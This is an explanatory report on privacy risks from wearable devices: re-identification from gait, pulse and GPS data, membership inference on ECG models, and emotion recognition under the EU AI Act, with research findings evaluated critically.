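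The table gives the highest percentage of correct answers for each task on the first collection. For sex, race and age group, "guessing" means always choosing the most common group. For the other tasks, it means picking a clip at random.

| What the model had to find | Guessing | Off-the-shelf model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer's sex | 60.7 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Wearer's race | 54.2 | 65.4 | 72.0 |
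| Wearer's age group | 79.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Another first-person clip by the same wearer | 0.6 | 4.9 | 81.3 |
| The wearer in outside footage | 0.6 | 7.3 | 50.3 |
| Another clip from the same place | not given | 28.6 | 89.2 |
| The same moment in outside footage | 0.1 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that off-the-shelf models can recover identity, scene, sex and race with 70–80% accuracy. Their results support this only for sex. Accuracy for race comes close to that range, but accuracy for identity and scene is far below it without extra training. The figure for age is less impressive than it looks because almost 80% of the wearers belonged to the same age group.

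One trained model matched a clip to another by the same wearer four times out of five, and found the wearer in outside footage half the time. Its accuracy fell only to 72% and 45%, respectively, on the clips from people's homes. The models used only eight frames per clip by default, so a short video is enough.

Some of this success may come from the surroundings. People who film at home keep filming the same kitchen, so software can identify them by recognising the kitchen instead of the person. A wearer who posts clips under a false name faces much the same risk of being identified either way.

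Li and colleagues also found that the wearer's hands were often the part of the picture that influenced one model most. Hands show skin colour and give clues to age and sex. But a separate classifier that used only hands got the wearer's sex right 45% of the time, worse than guessing, so the rest of the scene must matter too.

A retrieval-augmented attack improves the guesses further. Software searches a collection of ordinary videos for people who might be the wearer, then combines its guesses about them with its guess from the first-person clip. This raised the best result for sex to 79.5% and for race to 75.6%. The search can help even when it finds the wrong person, because that person is usually of the same sex and race as the wearer.

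Few strangers could get suitable footage, such as recordings from security cameras near where someone filmed, but a police force or a large video platform might. Paid annotators assigned the labels for sex, race and age by watching the outside footage, so these scores measure how well a model predicts the way a wearer looks to others.

The wearer's own clips may contain much plainer clues, such as a name on a letter, that anyone can read without a trained model. The reviewers in Nairobi saw bank cards and documents in footage from Meta's glasses.

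### The case for building these models

Researchers at Apple and Google built these models to detect disease. Many people with an irregular heartbeat or early heart failure don't know they have it, and a watch they already own could prompt them to see a doctor. Cao and colleagues argue that this could help people with little access to regular care. Some companies are also trying to infer stress and emotions from similar signals, which raises separate scientific and legal questions.

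False alarms are easier to accept in medicine. If a watch wrongly flags 1,900 people for a heart problem, a doctor can follow up with a proper test, though the wearers still worry and the tests cost money. An advertiser has no such test and no reason to run one, so a score that is useful to the wearer can be harmful when someone else acts on it.

An ageing clock's result needs careful explanation, because a wearer who learns that their pulse is "eight years too old" could easily take it as a diagnosis. A specialist interviewed by JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, points out that such a clock does not measure a person's true age, and that a wearable may reflect the heart's fitness without showing anything about the brain.

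The people in these studies had agreed to let researchers use their data. The results show what the readings can reveal, but not whether Apple or Google draws the same conclusions about ordinary customers. The volunteers also weren't typical. Apple's cohort was 62% male and 79% white, and everyone in it owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch and had chosen to join a health study. About 39% of those tested said they had been diagnosed with depression at some point. The models may do worse on other people, and the share of correct flags would change with how common each condition is.

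Checking this would require access that the companies don't give. Erturk and colleagues say the volunteers' consent terms prevent them from releasing the model, and Cao and colleagues say they keep their data closed to protect participants' privacy. Those are good reasons, since publishing everyone's pulse and movements would expose the volunteers. Karpurapu and colleagues call for a few large public datasets of health recordings and independent platforms for testing companies' models, citing the US government's long-running tests of face recognition as a precedent. They argue that patients should be able to choose to share their data for this purpose, with identifying details removed.

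## Can sensor data without a name be traced to a person or a place?

Before researchers share wearable recordings, they usually remove names, addresses and account numbers, broadly as US health-privacy rules require. This step, called de-identification, leaves the recording itself unchanged, so someone may be able to link it back to its owner through anything distinctive in the person's walk or pulse. GPS data can often be linked to a person with little more than a map. Linking pulse and motion data is also possible, but harder than the best-known results suggest, because most experiments involved small groups over short periods.

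### Why a walk or a pulse works like a signature

Leg length, weight, stiff joints, old injuries and habit all affect how a person walks. A wrist sensor records the walk as a pattern of arm swings and footfalls that repeats about once a second. A person's strides vary, but software can average out the differences over the hundreds of strides in a few minutes of walking. The shape of the pulse wave, which reflects the heart and arteries, also varies between people.

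*Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) shows how software can turn each second of walking into 432 numbers. The method pairs the acceleration at every moment with the acceleration 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds earlier. It sorts the pairs into three grids of 144 cells, one for each delay, and counts the pairs in each cell. The counts describe the rhythm and force of the steps, so they differ between someone with a heavy, even tread and someone who shuffles.

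To trace unnamed sensor data to a person, an attacker needs a second recording of the same person with a name attached. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical employer whose wellness programme collects activity data under employees' names. A healthcare provider then gives the employer "anonymous" patient records that include activity data. By matching the two, the employer could learn which employee has which illness.

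An attacker could also get a named sample from a workout the wearer posted publicly, a data breach or a stolen watch. Lange, Christen and colleagues (2023) add in *Slice it up* that the attacker could work for the company that promised anonymity.

Strangers would find it much harder to identify someone from a pulse than from a face, because the web is full of named photos but has no comparable search engine for pulses. A watch maker, however, may hold years of readings under its customers' names. If it obtained an anonymous dataset that included some of those customers, it could use those readings to look for them.

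### What the experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from a systematic review of 72 studies, *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023). Software in these studies typically identified 86% to 100% of people correctly. The shortest recording needed, where studies reported it, ranged from one second to five minutes. In one study, software told 30 people apart without a mistake from ten seconds of wrist movement. In another, it picked the right person out of 51 in 96% of cases from 50 seconds of toothbrushing.

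These groups were tiny compared with a smartwatch maker's customer base. Of the 72 studies, 68 had between 3 and 73 participants, and the largest had 421. A bigger group is likely to contain more people who walk alike, which could make them harder to tell apart. The four largest studies got results similar to the others, but even they included only a few hundred people at most. Only four studies in the review used the optical pulse sensor found in most smartwatches, while 17 used brain-wave sensors.

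The groups were also closed, meaning the software always had a complete list of participants, which included the person it was trying to identify. A real attacker often does not know whether the target is in the dataset. If the target is missing, software that picks the closest match will identify the wrong person.

*Slice it up* reports perfect re-identification, but on an easy test. Lange and colleagues used 36-minute wristband recordings of 15 people, which included pulse, movement, skin temperature and sweat. They cut a short sample from each recording and searched for the person it came from. They compared signals with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one signal in time to fit another as closely as possible and then measures the remaining difference. The best version of the attack divided each person's recording into slices as long as the sample and kept the closest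 match. Samples of 16 seconds were enough to identify all 15 people.

Each sample came from the same session as the recording it had to match, although the researchers discarded about 16 seconds on either side of the cut between the two. Skin temperature, sweat and the fit of the strap change little in half an hour, so the software could have relied on those conditions as much as on traits of the person.

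The attack also succeeded among 10,000 synthetic people, using samples of about nine minutes. Their data came from a model trained on the original 15 volunteers. Lange and colleagues argue that the synthetic people resemble one another more than real people do, which would make the test harder. They may be right, but data from 15 volunteers isn't enough to establish how much the pulses of 10,000 real people vary.

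Two earlier attacks combined pulse and motion signals. *PRI-Attack* (Alam, 2021) examined how a person's heart and breathing rates behave during particular hand gestures. It reached at most about 71% accuracy in groups of 5 to 28 people, and accuracy tended to fall as the groups grew. *PhysioGait* (OSullivan and Alam, 2022) improved the method and reported 93% accuracy for 35 people and 89% for 63.

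The 2022 groups combined volunteers from separate studies, including young video-game players, students making sandwiches and adults over 75. Telling a gamer from an 80-year-old is easier than telling two gamers apart. The papers' accuracy formula also counts correctly ruling people out, so 89% may not mean that the software named 89% of people. Both papers warn that a surveillance camera could supply the named sample by measuring someone's pulse from a distance, but neither tested this, as all their data came from wearables.

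Larger studies give a better idea of the risk. Koffman and colleagues used three minutes of walking from each person, taken from wrist recordings that a US national health survey collected over a week of ordinary life. Their best model ranked the right person in the top 1% of candidates 96% of the time. That is high accuracy for a group of more than 10,000 people, but the top 1% still contains over 100 of them. An attacker who also knew the target's age and sex could shorten the list considerably.

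Na and colleagues show how much such details matter. They used activity data from 14,451 people in earlier rounds of the same survey, totalled in 20-minute blocks. They trained software on data from Monday to Wednesday, then tested whether it could recognise the same people from their Thursday and Friday data. With both activity data and demographic details, it matched about 95% of adults. With only the demographic details (age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth), it still matched about 81%. Activity data alone matched only about 6%, though that is far better than guessing, which would match about one adult in 4,700.

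Step counts identify people even less reliably. Surma and colleagues tested whether software could tell that two days of step counts came from the same person, using data from German volunteers who wore a sensor on the thigh. Their best AUROC was 0.78, which means that in a search among 1,000 people, roughly 220 strangers would look like a better match than the right person.

### Does the signature last?

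An attacker's named sample may be months older than the anonymous one, and in the meantime people gain weight, hurt a knee or buy new shoes. In an earlier dataset of 153 people, Koffman and colleagues identified 98% correctly, but only 54% when the two samples were at least a week apart. A 54% success rate is still a serious privacy problem, but the drop suggests that many of the near-perfect results depend partly on both samples coming from the same session.

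Most of the studies in the review can't show whether people stay identifiable over time, because they collected all their data in one session or within a short period. In one of the exceptions, a small study using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which measure the heart's electrical activity, software recognised five firefighters from single heartbeats recorded up to six months after the training data. The shape of a person's heartbeat may well be more stable than their walk, but five people are too few to tell.

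Samples are probably also harder to match across different devices, because makers sample and filter their signals differently. The large activity studies gave everyone the same model of sensor, worn in the same place, so they do not show whether a sample from an Apple Watch could be matched to one from the same person's Fitbit.

Chikwetu and colleagues suggest that if researchers knew how long each signal remained recognisable, they could wait that long before publishing the data. But better software may lengthen the period, and nobody can withdraw a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

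### Can a model reveal who was in its training data?

A company may keep its recordings private but let others use a model trained on them. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The attacker gives the model a recording of that person and checks the output for signs that the model was trained on their data. For example, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of a signal may do so more accurately for people whose data was in the training set.

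Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a person's ECG data had been used to train a model, using four types of model and five public ECG databases. One database contains only patients with congestive heart failure, so learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

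The attacks were strongest when the model returned an embedding, the list of numbers it computes from a recording. The researchers set the attack to wrongly flag about 1% of people who were not in the training data. In two small databases, including the heart-failure one, it detected every person tested who was in the training data, for two of the four model types. In the database with the most recordings, it detected between 6% and 28% of such people, depending on the model. A single score usually revealed less than an embedding in the larger databases, but with some models it still exposed many people in the small ones.

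The perfect results should be treated with caution. The two small databases contain only about 15 people each, and the researchers had to divide those people between building the attack, setting its threshold and testing it, which left too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. The non-members also came from other databases, which used different equipment and sampling rates, so the attack may have detected differences between recorders rather than between patients.

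Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that linking someone to a particular hospital or study is itself a loss of privacy. That is true of the heart-failure database, but making such a link is a weaker result than detecting one individual among patients of the same hospital. The findings give some support to Apple's caution about releasing its health model, although any one of that model's 160,000 participants should be harder to detect than a member of a group of 15.

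### Why a route names its owner

GPS data can be traced to a person without a second, named recording for comparison, because a map links the coordinates to addresses. A run that starts and ends at the same door three mornings a week almost certainly belongs to someone who lives there, and property records or a people-search site may supply the name. Living in a block of flats makes the person somewhat harder to identify, but a regular weekday trip to one office removes much of that difficulty. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* describes a researcher whose map of a single week of his own travel showed where he lived and worked.

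A person's movements are distinctive even when the data doesn't include a home address. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, which gave locations only to the nearest mast and times only to the hour. Four points were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who knew where a person had been at four times, perhaps from social media posts, could probably have found the rest of that person's movements in the records.

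In November 2017 Strava, an app for recording and sharing runs and rides, published a world map that combined about a billion of its users' activities and showed no names. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that the map revealed military bases. Hardly anyone but foreign soldiers used the app in parts of Afghanistan and Syria, so their jogging routes showed the outlines of their bases instead of blending in with thousands of others, as routes did in London or New York. Strava later stopped showing roads and paths that very few people had used, and limited street-level detail to registered users.

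Unlike the heatmap, which exposed places, a map from the Finnish watch maker Polar exposed individual users. In July 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat and the Dutch news site De Correspondent reported that anyone could pick a workout on the map and see that user's other workouts back to 2014. The reporters looked for workouts at military bases and intelligence agencies, then checked where else the same people started their runs. They found more than 6,000 users at sensitive sites and could trace many of them to their homes. Polar suspended the map.

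A guard's route can also reveal where the person they protect will be. In October 2024 *Le Monde* found Strava accounts belonging to bodyguards of Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. Guards often arrive before the leader and go running from the hotel. One US agent recorded a run from a San Francisco hotel in 2023, hours before Biden arrived for talks with China's president. The US Secret Service said its protective work had not suffered.

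In January 2025 *Le Monde* reported that crew members from France's nuclear submarine base had posted runs on Strava. When a group of them stopped posting for weeks and then resumed, the gap suggested when their submarine had been on patrol. In July the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported that bodyguards' Strava posts had revealed the movements and private address of the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson.

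Most of these people knew they were sharing their runs but had not considered what someone could learn from hundreds of runs together. Intelligence services target few ordinary wearers, but a stalker can study publicly shared routes in the same way.

### Why hidden zones can fail

Fitness apps let users hide the part of a route near their home. If the hidden area is a circle centred on the home, the visible part of each route ends at the circle's edge. After several runs in different directions, these endpoints outline the circle and reveal the home at its centre. A bigger circle does not solve this, because the home is still at the centre.

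A 2018 study by Hassan, Hussain and Bates, cited by Surma and colleagues, examined a month of public posts on a popular fitness service and estimated that an attacker could find the hidden location of about 95% of moderately active users. By the time the study was published, the affected companies had adopted countermeasures that the researchers had proposed. The proposals included blurring the edge of the zone around a hidden location so that it was harder to work out the center.

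In 2022, researchers at KU Leuven showed that protected places could still be found because a workout's total distance could include the hidden stretch. They combined that distance with a street map to narrow down where the route could have started, and located up to 85% of protected places. Surma and colleagues also mention work that predicted routes from elevation profiles, so removing the map but leaving the elevation graph may not hide the route.

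Since 2021 Strava has let users hide the start and end of every activity, wherever it takes place, or hide the whole map. The first option helps a bodyguard staying in an unfamiliar hotel, who would not have set up a privacy zone there. Hiding the map gives the strongest protection against other users, but it also prevents friends from seeing or following the route. Neither option hides the route from Strava.

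### What helps, and what it costs

Making the data coarser is the simplest protection. Na and colleagues repeated their test with activity totaled over longer periods. The table shows the share of adults that their better method matched in the 2003–2004 survey.

| Activity added up over | Activity alone | Activity with demographic details |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5.9% | 94.9% |
| 1 hour | 5.6% | 94.0% |
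| 4 hours | 2.1% | 91.7% |
| 24 hours | 0.2% | 87.0% |

Reducing activity data to daily totals makes it almost useless to an attacker on its own, but barely protects people whose exact age, income and country of birth are in the same file. For data like this, giving ages and incomes in broad bands would probably protect people more than making the step data less detailed. However, daily totals cannot show a limp or a restless night, and broad bands make it harder to check whether a medical model works for small groups.

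Making gaze data less precise can sometimes protect privacy with little loss of accuracy. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) measured how well software could identify people from a headset's record of where they looked. Making the output less precise reduced correct identification from 72.6% to 38.1% and added 0.29 degrees of error. The privacy gain is worth that error for an app that needs to detect which button someone is looking at, though data that identifies people 38% of the time is hardly anonymous. The study had no separate sessions, so it does not show that people's gaze would identify them later.

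Adding random noise has a similar effect. Lange and colleagues tested it on a model that detects stress, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Light noise lowered the score only from 0.88 to 0.87. Four times as much noise lowered it to 0.71 and cut the best attack's success rate from 100% to between 25% and 42%, depending on how much the attacker knew about the sensors. A random guess among 15 people would be right about 7% of the time, so the noise reduced the risk without removing it, and it gave no guarantee against a cleverer attack.

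Differential privacy guarantees that a published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data, the probability of any result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

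Suppose an app publishes how many people ran on one street, counting each person once. To achieve ε = 0.1, it can add random noise that is typically about 10 in either direction. That noise leaves a count of 1,000 useful but hides a count of 3. On a full map, someone who runs on 200 streets affects 200 counts, so the app would have to add about 200 times as much noise to each count or limit how many streets each person can contribute.

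Differential privacy can also limit membership inference. If a company trains a model with ε = 1, no attack with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect more than 2.7% of members. But the noise added in training makes the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be worst for small groups of patients, who are also the most exposed to membership inference.

The guarantee covers individuals, not groups. If 200 soldiers run around the same base, noise of about 10 will hide whether any one of them was there but leave the base clearly visible. Na and colleagues recommend combining the data of many people, which has the same limitation, as Strava's heatmap showed. Leaving out places with few users hides remote bases better, unless enough soldiers there use the app, but it also removes quiet rural paths that walkers might want to find.

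Controlled access limits who can see sensor data without removing detail from it. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson’s disease* describes data that researchers at the University of Bristol split into two parts. Anyone can download the anonymous part, but researchers must apply for the wrist-motion recordings because of the risk of re-identification. The recordings remain detailed enough to study how patients turn or stand up.

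Applying for controlled access to data takes time, and Chikwetu and colleagues accept that this may discourage citizen scientists. They still oppose using their findings to block data sharing, because withholding data could slow life-saving research and leave medical models biased. Controlled access suits this kind of research better than adding heavy noise to the data, which could hide the tremor that doctors want to measure. But it relies on trusting the people who get access, since an approved researcher who has a sample from a named person could still try to match it to the shared data.

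## Can a wearable read emotions, and what does the EU AI Act allow?

Many watches and rings give the wearer a stress score, and some apps name a mood. Software infers both from the pulse, the skin or the voice, because no sensor measures them directly. It is much better at detecting that someone is worked up than at telling whether they are angry, frightened or delighted. The EU's AI Act bars employers and schools from drawing such inferences, with narrow exceptions, but mostly allows them elsewhere.

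### How devices estimate stress and mood

Most stress scores start from heart-rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats. When a person is calm, the nerve that slows the heart acts more strongly as they breathe out than as they breathe in, so the gaps between beats keep changing. Under stress that nerve has less influence, so the heart speeds up and the gaps become more even.

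A common measure of this is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Software takes the difference between each gap between heartbeats and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds differ by 50, 60 and 50, which gives an RMSSD of about 54 milliseconds. Gaps of 700, 710, 695 and 705 milliseconds give only about 12. A real device uses minutes of heartbeats and converts the result to a simpler scale, which runs from 0 to 100 on Garmin's watches.

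Some devices also measure skin conductance by passing a tiny current between two points on the skin. Sweat conducts electricity well, and the nerves that control the sweat glands are part of the body's fight-or-flight system. Conductance therefore rises within a few seconds of a fright, but it also rises in a warm room.

Voice software measures features such as pitch, loudness and speed, and compares them with recordings labeled, for example, "angry" or "happy". Those labels usually record the emotion a listener heard or an actor performed, so the software learns how people sound, which may not match how they feel.

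Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales. Arousal is how activated someone is, and valence is how pleasant the feeling is. Fear, fury and excitement all have high arousal, and all can make the heart race and the palms sweat. A 2018 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Erika Siegel pooled 202 laboratory studies and found that many bodily signals rose during emotions, but in no pattern that clearly separated one emotion from another. Voices are ambiguous too, since people tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch both when they are thrilled and when they are furious.

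### From the laboratory to daily life

Stress detectors can perform well in a laboratory. Lange and colleagues re-identified people using 15 wristband recordings from WESAD, a dataset that researchers at Bosch and the University of Siegen released in 2018. The volunteers gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel, and at other times watched funny videos or sat reading. The best software distinguished stress from the other states with about 93% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 80% when it also had to tell amusement from a neutral state.

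These conditions make stress unusually easy to detect. The researchers knew exactly when the stress began, it was strong, and nobody was climbing stairs or drinking coffee. Stress is also rarer in ordinary life. If a wearer is stressed for a tenth of the day, and a detector correctly classifies 93% of both stressed and unstressed moments, about two in five of its alerts will still be wrong.

Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) describes a much larger test in daily life, by Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues. The5krunner's *Garmin Vivosmart can’t measure stress* (2025) reports that 781 students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for three months and answered surveys on their phones up to four times a day. Each survey had 18 to 21 questions, many on a seven-point scale, according to slides by Siepe (2025). The researchers could then compare each student's answers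 with the watch's data.

The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025) quotes the paper as finding "very weak to no associations" between self-reported stress and the watch's readings for most of the students. In a quarter of cases the watch gave the opposite result, according to a press digest from Leiden University. A score unrelated to someone's feelings will often point the wrong way by chance, so this doesn't mean the watch was systematically backwards. Self-reported tiredness also matched the watch's readings poorly. The University of Marburg's *New publication about EMA* reports that the watch did well on sleep. This is probably because sleep has clearer physical signs, such as lying still for hours.

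Fried explains in Athletech News' *Smartwatch stress scores rarely match reality, researchers say* that the watch relies on heart rate and its variability, which change for many reasons. The5krunner points out that the Vivosmart 4 dates from 2018, so a newer watch might do better. But a better sensor would mainly measure the pulse more accurately, and even an accurate pulse reading can't distinguish stress from excitement.

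Garmin could fairly reply that its score measures physical strain, which people don't always notice. The students' answers are also an imperfect standard, since someone may feel fine while their body is fighting an infection. The study is strong evidence against treating the score as a measure of how someone feels, but much weaker evidence against using it to track physical strain.

*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) also found that Garmin's stress score was only marginally useful for predicting the stress people reported. The score did track heart rate and heart-rate variability, but plain heart rate had the strongest association with reported stress. The body's response to mental stress also depended on a person's sex and usual heart-rate variability, so the same formula may suit some wearers better than others.

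Amazon's Halo band, announced in August 2020, analysed the voice instead. An optional feature called Tone used the band's microphones to sample the wearer's speech through the day and rate it for energy and positivity, which correspond roughly to arousal and valence. Amazon presented Tone as a way for wearers to learn how they sounded to other people, a more modest claim than reading their emotions, and said the phone deleted the speech after analysing it. Many reviewers still found it intrusive. Amazon shut down the Halo line in 2023.

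Emotion sensing can do harm even when it is inaccurate. A manager who believes a wrong score can act on it, and it is hard for an employee to prove that they were not angry at a particular time. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists limited reliability among the main shortcomings of emotion recognition and notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

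### What counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to work out what people feel or intend from their biometric data. Each part of this definition excludes some systems.

The Act applies only to AI software. A stress score from a trained model is covered, but one that comes entirely from a formula written by people may not be. Whether a system counts as emotion recognition also depends on its purpose, so a watch that records heart rate for fitness does not become one just because someone could use its data to infer emotions.

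The data has to be biometric, a term the AI Act defines more broadly than the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law. Both definitions cover personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but the GDPR also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The European Commission explains that the AI Act leaves out this condition because it also covers systems that use the body for other purposes. The draft gives heartbeats, gait, voice and typing rhythm as example sources. A pulse reading that nobody uses to identify the wearer may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR, although the GDPR may still protect it as health data.

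A maker could contest this reading because, under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages that introduce it), "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition. But a narrower reading that required identification would make little sense for the emotion rules, since software can classify a customer as sounding angry without identifying them.

Software that infers someone's mood from how they type uses biometric data, but software that infers it from what they typed does not. The same reasoning should apply to recording pendants. A pendant that detects sadness in the wearer's tone of voice would come under the emotion rules, but one that transcribes the speech and looks for sad sentences probably would not. The transcribing pendant may well be more accurate, and the wearer may find it just as intrusive.

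### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned the sale and use of AI to infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The Act's stated reasons for it are the weak science behind emotion recognition and the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee or pupil can't easily refuse a device that their employer or school wants them to wear. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

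The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the guidelines, the ban covers intentions as well as emotions, although the article mentions only emotions. It also notes that the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, and that "workplace" means any setting in which someone performs work. The guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so a recruiter cannot use smart glasses to judge whether a candidate is nervous.

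The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that they do not cover general wellbeing, so a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work remains banned. The Commission also rules out health and safety as a justification for general monitoring of stress levels at work. A medical use means something closer to a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not catching thieves.

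A burnout detector would rely on much the same signals that failed to match the Leiden students' own reports, and an employee with a high score might lose a promotion instead of getting help. An employer who wants to spot burnout early can still ask people how they are or measure their working hours.

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) points out in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

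### Emotion or physical state?

One of the Act's recitals classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. For example, a broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile, but the software would be recognising emotions if it inferred from the smiles that they were happy.

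Stress is hard to place in either group. The recital's examples of emotions include anger, shame and excitement, but not stress. Stress can involve both a racing heart, which is physical, and a feeling of being overwhelmed, which is not. The Commission's 2025 guidelines seem to treat stress monitoring at work as covered, but a maker could argue that its device's stress score measures physical strain, much as a fatigue score would.

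The same heart-rate variability data can feed a score for emotion or for physical condition, so whether the AI Act treats the software as emotion recognition depends on what the maker says it is for. This gives makers an incentive to rename scores, for example by calling a stress score "recovery" or "readiness". The European Commission says a company cannot avoid the rules by claiming to detect an angry "attitude" instead of anger. A regulator would have to consider the label, what the app tells people, and what they do with that information.

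### The rules everywhere else

The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that other emotion recognition remains legal under the Act. In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban with exceptions for uses such as health and research. Legislators instead classified the remaining systems as high-risk and required notice.

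High-risk status mainly affects the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider has to manage the risks, use suitable training data, test for accuracy, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. These duties could help a lot here, because a company would have to document how well its mood detector works before selling it.

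The Commission's draft gives the example of a smartwatch that uses voice or heart rate to monitor whether its wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored. It classifies the watch as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. In *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, heise online expected this example to cause discussion in the wearables industry.

Makers can reasonably argue that the wearer chose the watch and wants the information. Some autistic people, for example, may find it useful to have help noticing that they are becoming distressed. Testing and paperwork could also drive small companies out of the market. But most makers keep readings on their own servers, so others may hold the score even if the app shows it only to the wearer. A wrong score can also harm a wearer who acts on it, even if nobody else sees it.

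A provider can sometimes avoid high-risk status by showing that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal aspects such as health or behaviour, as a mood monitor seems to do.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), adoption should follow by the end of the year.

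The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give notice. Under the European Commission's final guidelines (2026), deployers must tell everyone exposed to emotion recognition, including children, that it is operating, no later than when the exposure begins. They must also give notice if they analyse a recording later. A game might show a message before it starts recording the player's face, and a shop could put a sign at the door. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal use legal. The Act does not require deployers to explain why they are using the system, though data-protection law may.

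Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives "a wearable that infers mood" as an example of a system that triggers this duty. A notice adds little for the person who bought the watch, but it matters more to someone talking to the wearer of a pendant that analyses every voice in the room.

### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation states that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance harder than expected. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

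The amendments did not change the emotion ban or the duty to give notice. They postponed the high-risk duties (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and added two bans on AI that generates sexual imagery. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, sorting people by certain sensitive traits, untargeted scraping of faces, and most live identification by police | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
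| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2028 |

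Until December 2027, a company can sell a mood-reading watch in the EU without meeting the Act's requirements on accuracy and testing. Systems already on sale by then will mostly remain exempt after that date, unless their makers significantly change the design. People exposed to the watch must be notified in the meantime, but the notice doesn't have to include how often the watch is wrong.

### Four cases

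A runner checks the stress score on her watch to decide whether to train hard. If the score estimates how well her body has recovered, it describes a physical state, and the emotion rules do not apply. If the app also tells her that she seems anxious, the draft would classify the app as high-risk, and its maker would have duties from December 2027. If she wears the watch at work, the ban is unlikely to cover a score that only she sees. It has no explicit exception for employees who monitor themselves, but its purpose is to protect people from their employers.

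The answer changes if she runs professionally and her club receives the score, because the club is her employer and the track is her workplace. The club could look at her fatigue, but scoring her anxiety before a race would be illegal unless it met the medical or safety exception.

A call centre's headset picks up the agent's voice, and the phone line carries the customer's. Software that detects anger in the customer's voice is legal but high-risk, and the company must tell the customer about it. Under the draft, this applies whether or not the system knows who the customer is. Using the same software on the agent's voice is illegal, though the 2025 guidelines allow an exception for training if the results don't reach the human-resources department or affect the agent's job.

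The company would have to separate the customer's voice from the agent's and be able to show that it analyses only the customer's. It would also have to avoid grading agents on their customers' anger, because such grading would bring back much of the pressure that the ban is meant to prevent. Such grading may not count as inferring the agent's emotions, but the Act separately treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. The company could also avoid the ban by analysing transcripts, since software that looks for irritated words does not use biometric data.

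A lorry driver wears a band that vibrates when his pulse and movements suggest he is falling asleep. The band is not an emotion recognition system, because fatigue is a physical state, so his employer doesn't need the safety exception. The draft reaches the same conclusion about in-car cameras that detect drowsiness.

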